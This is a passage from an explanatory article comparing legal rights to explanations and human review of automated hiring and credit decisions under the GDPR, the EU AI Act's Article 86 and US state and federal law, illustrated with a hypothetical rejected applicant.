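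The ruling is also stricter on trade secrets than either state's rules. In Colorado, the business decides what to withhold and only has to tell the person that it has done so. Under the GDPR, a company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests. A national law cannot impose a blanket ban on disclosing trade secrets.

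The right applies to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, the same court held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A company that sells scores may therefore have to explain them, even if a human at the lender signs the refusal.

If Leah lived in Vienna, she could ask the employer for an explanation and should normally get it within a month. Following the court's suggestion, the employer might write, "We recorded four months of relevant experience. With twelve, you would have qualified for an interview." This would lead her to the error more directly than any other explanation, and she could have the record corrected. The GDPR also restricts fully automated rejections. Where it allows them because of a contract or her consent, she could ask for human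 intervention and contest the result.

### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" when a business or public body makes certain decisions about them based on output from a high-risk AI system. Many hiring and credit-scoring systems count as high-risk. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if a human is involved, provided the decision significantly affects the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

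Article 86 combines the two approaches. If a recruiter had rejected Leah after seeing her score, she could ask what part the score played and what the "main elements" of the decision were. The act doesn't define that term, so it is unclear whether the employer would have to mention the four months or could just say "experience". The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so people will probably use it mainly for decisions that are not fully automated.

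The act originally made Article 86 apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the main rules for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and credit to December 2, 2027. The European Commission's original proposal delayed the part of the act that classifies systems as high-risk, but not Article 86. A person could therefore argue that the right already exists, but a business could reply that no system is yet legally high-risk, so December 2027 is the safer date to rely on.

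### The regimes compared

| | FCRA (jobs, housing) | Colorado | California | GDPR after *Dun & Bradstreet* | EU AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | In force | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 | In force | August 2026 on paper; December 2027 is safer |
| Trigger | Rejection because of a consumer report | Adverse outcome that a system's output influenced | Important decision without human involvement | Solely automated decision with significant effects | Harmful decision based on a high-risk system's output |
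| Content | Agency's name and rights, but no reasons | Decision and system's role; August draft adds principal reasons | How the system used the person's data, its output and the outcome | Procedure and principles applied to the person's data | System's role and main elements of the decision |
| Timing | Copy of report before a job rejection; notice afterwards | Notice before use; account within 30 days | Notice before use; explanation within 45 days of a request, with extensions | Usually within a month of a request | On request, with no set deadline |
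| Trade secrets | No special rule | Business may withhold them but must tell the person | Business may withhold them | Authority or court weighs the interests | No special rule; other laws may limit disclosure |
| Right to contest | Dispute the report with the agency | Correct data; human review if commercially reasonable | Opt-out or human appeal, except for some hiring tools | Correct data; human intervention in many cases | None of its own |
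| Enforcer | Federal agencies and states; some private suits | Attorney general only | State privacy agency and attorney general | Data protection authorities and courts | National market surveillance authorities |

### Reasons or a description of the system

A description of the system can be the same for every applicant, so it seldom helps anyone find an error in their own case. If Leah's employer rejected 500 people, it could send them all the letter about scores below 60, and none of them would know what to check. A reason is also easier to disprove than a description. An applicant with ten years of experience who is rejected for lack of experience knows that either the record or the explanation is false.

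But a description can be accurate even when the reasons are uncertain. Different attribution methods can give different reasons for the same decision, and a language model's explanation of its own decision may omit what changed the answer. A business can still state which system it used, which data went in and whether a human reviewed the result. A description given before the system is used can also help people who are never rejected. If a school announces that its software reads applicants' social media, parents can object before the software is used on anyone.

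Reason lists also suit lending better than selection for a fixed number of places. A lender can approve everyone who passes its cut-off, but an employer with 10 interview places has to reject 77 of 87 applicants however good they are. The applicant in 11th place may have no weakness to report. The employer could compare her with the ten it chose, much as a lender compares a refused applicant with people who narrowly passed. But ten people are too few for stable averages, and her reasons would change if one of them had not applied. The employer should at least disclose her rank and the number of places, because "insufficient experience" would suggest that she had failed to meet a standard.

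### The case for human review

Unlike an explanation, a human review can change the outcome. A reviewer can consider facts the software had no field for, such as a supervisor's job in the army that doesn't fit the employer's categories. The review can work even if the applicant doesn't understand the model or the stated reasons are wrong. Colorado's definition is fairly demanding. The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, must consider the available primary evidence, and must not default to the system's output.

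Leah's case shows how a review can fail. A reviewer who looks only at the agency's report will see four months of experience, correctly apply the twelve-month requirement and reject her again. If he also reads her résumé, which lists the job missing from the report, he may notice the discrepancy. He is much more likely to notice it if she points it out, but she can do that only if she knows she was rejected for insufficient experience. Thornhill makes the same argument for giving people decision-specific reasons before they seek a review.

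Review also takes time, and the employer may have filled the job by then. Thornhill proposes protecting people from avoidable harm while a review is pending, which in hiring might mean holding the job open. Such protection would be reasonable for a bank account or a public benefit, but expensive for an employer that needs a supervisor next week. Colorado's "commercially reasonable" limit may let a business with thousands of applicants refuse most requests for review. The people who most need a review may also be the least likely to ask for one, whereas a business can automatically send reasons to everyone.

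A human review therefore seems most valuable when the applicant already has the reasons. Under the Colorado act, Leah's employer must make sure its reviewer can understand the principal factors behind her score. Sending Leah the same information would take little extra work, and she is most likely to notice that a job is missing.
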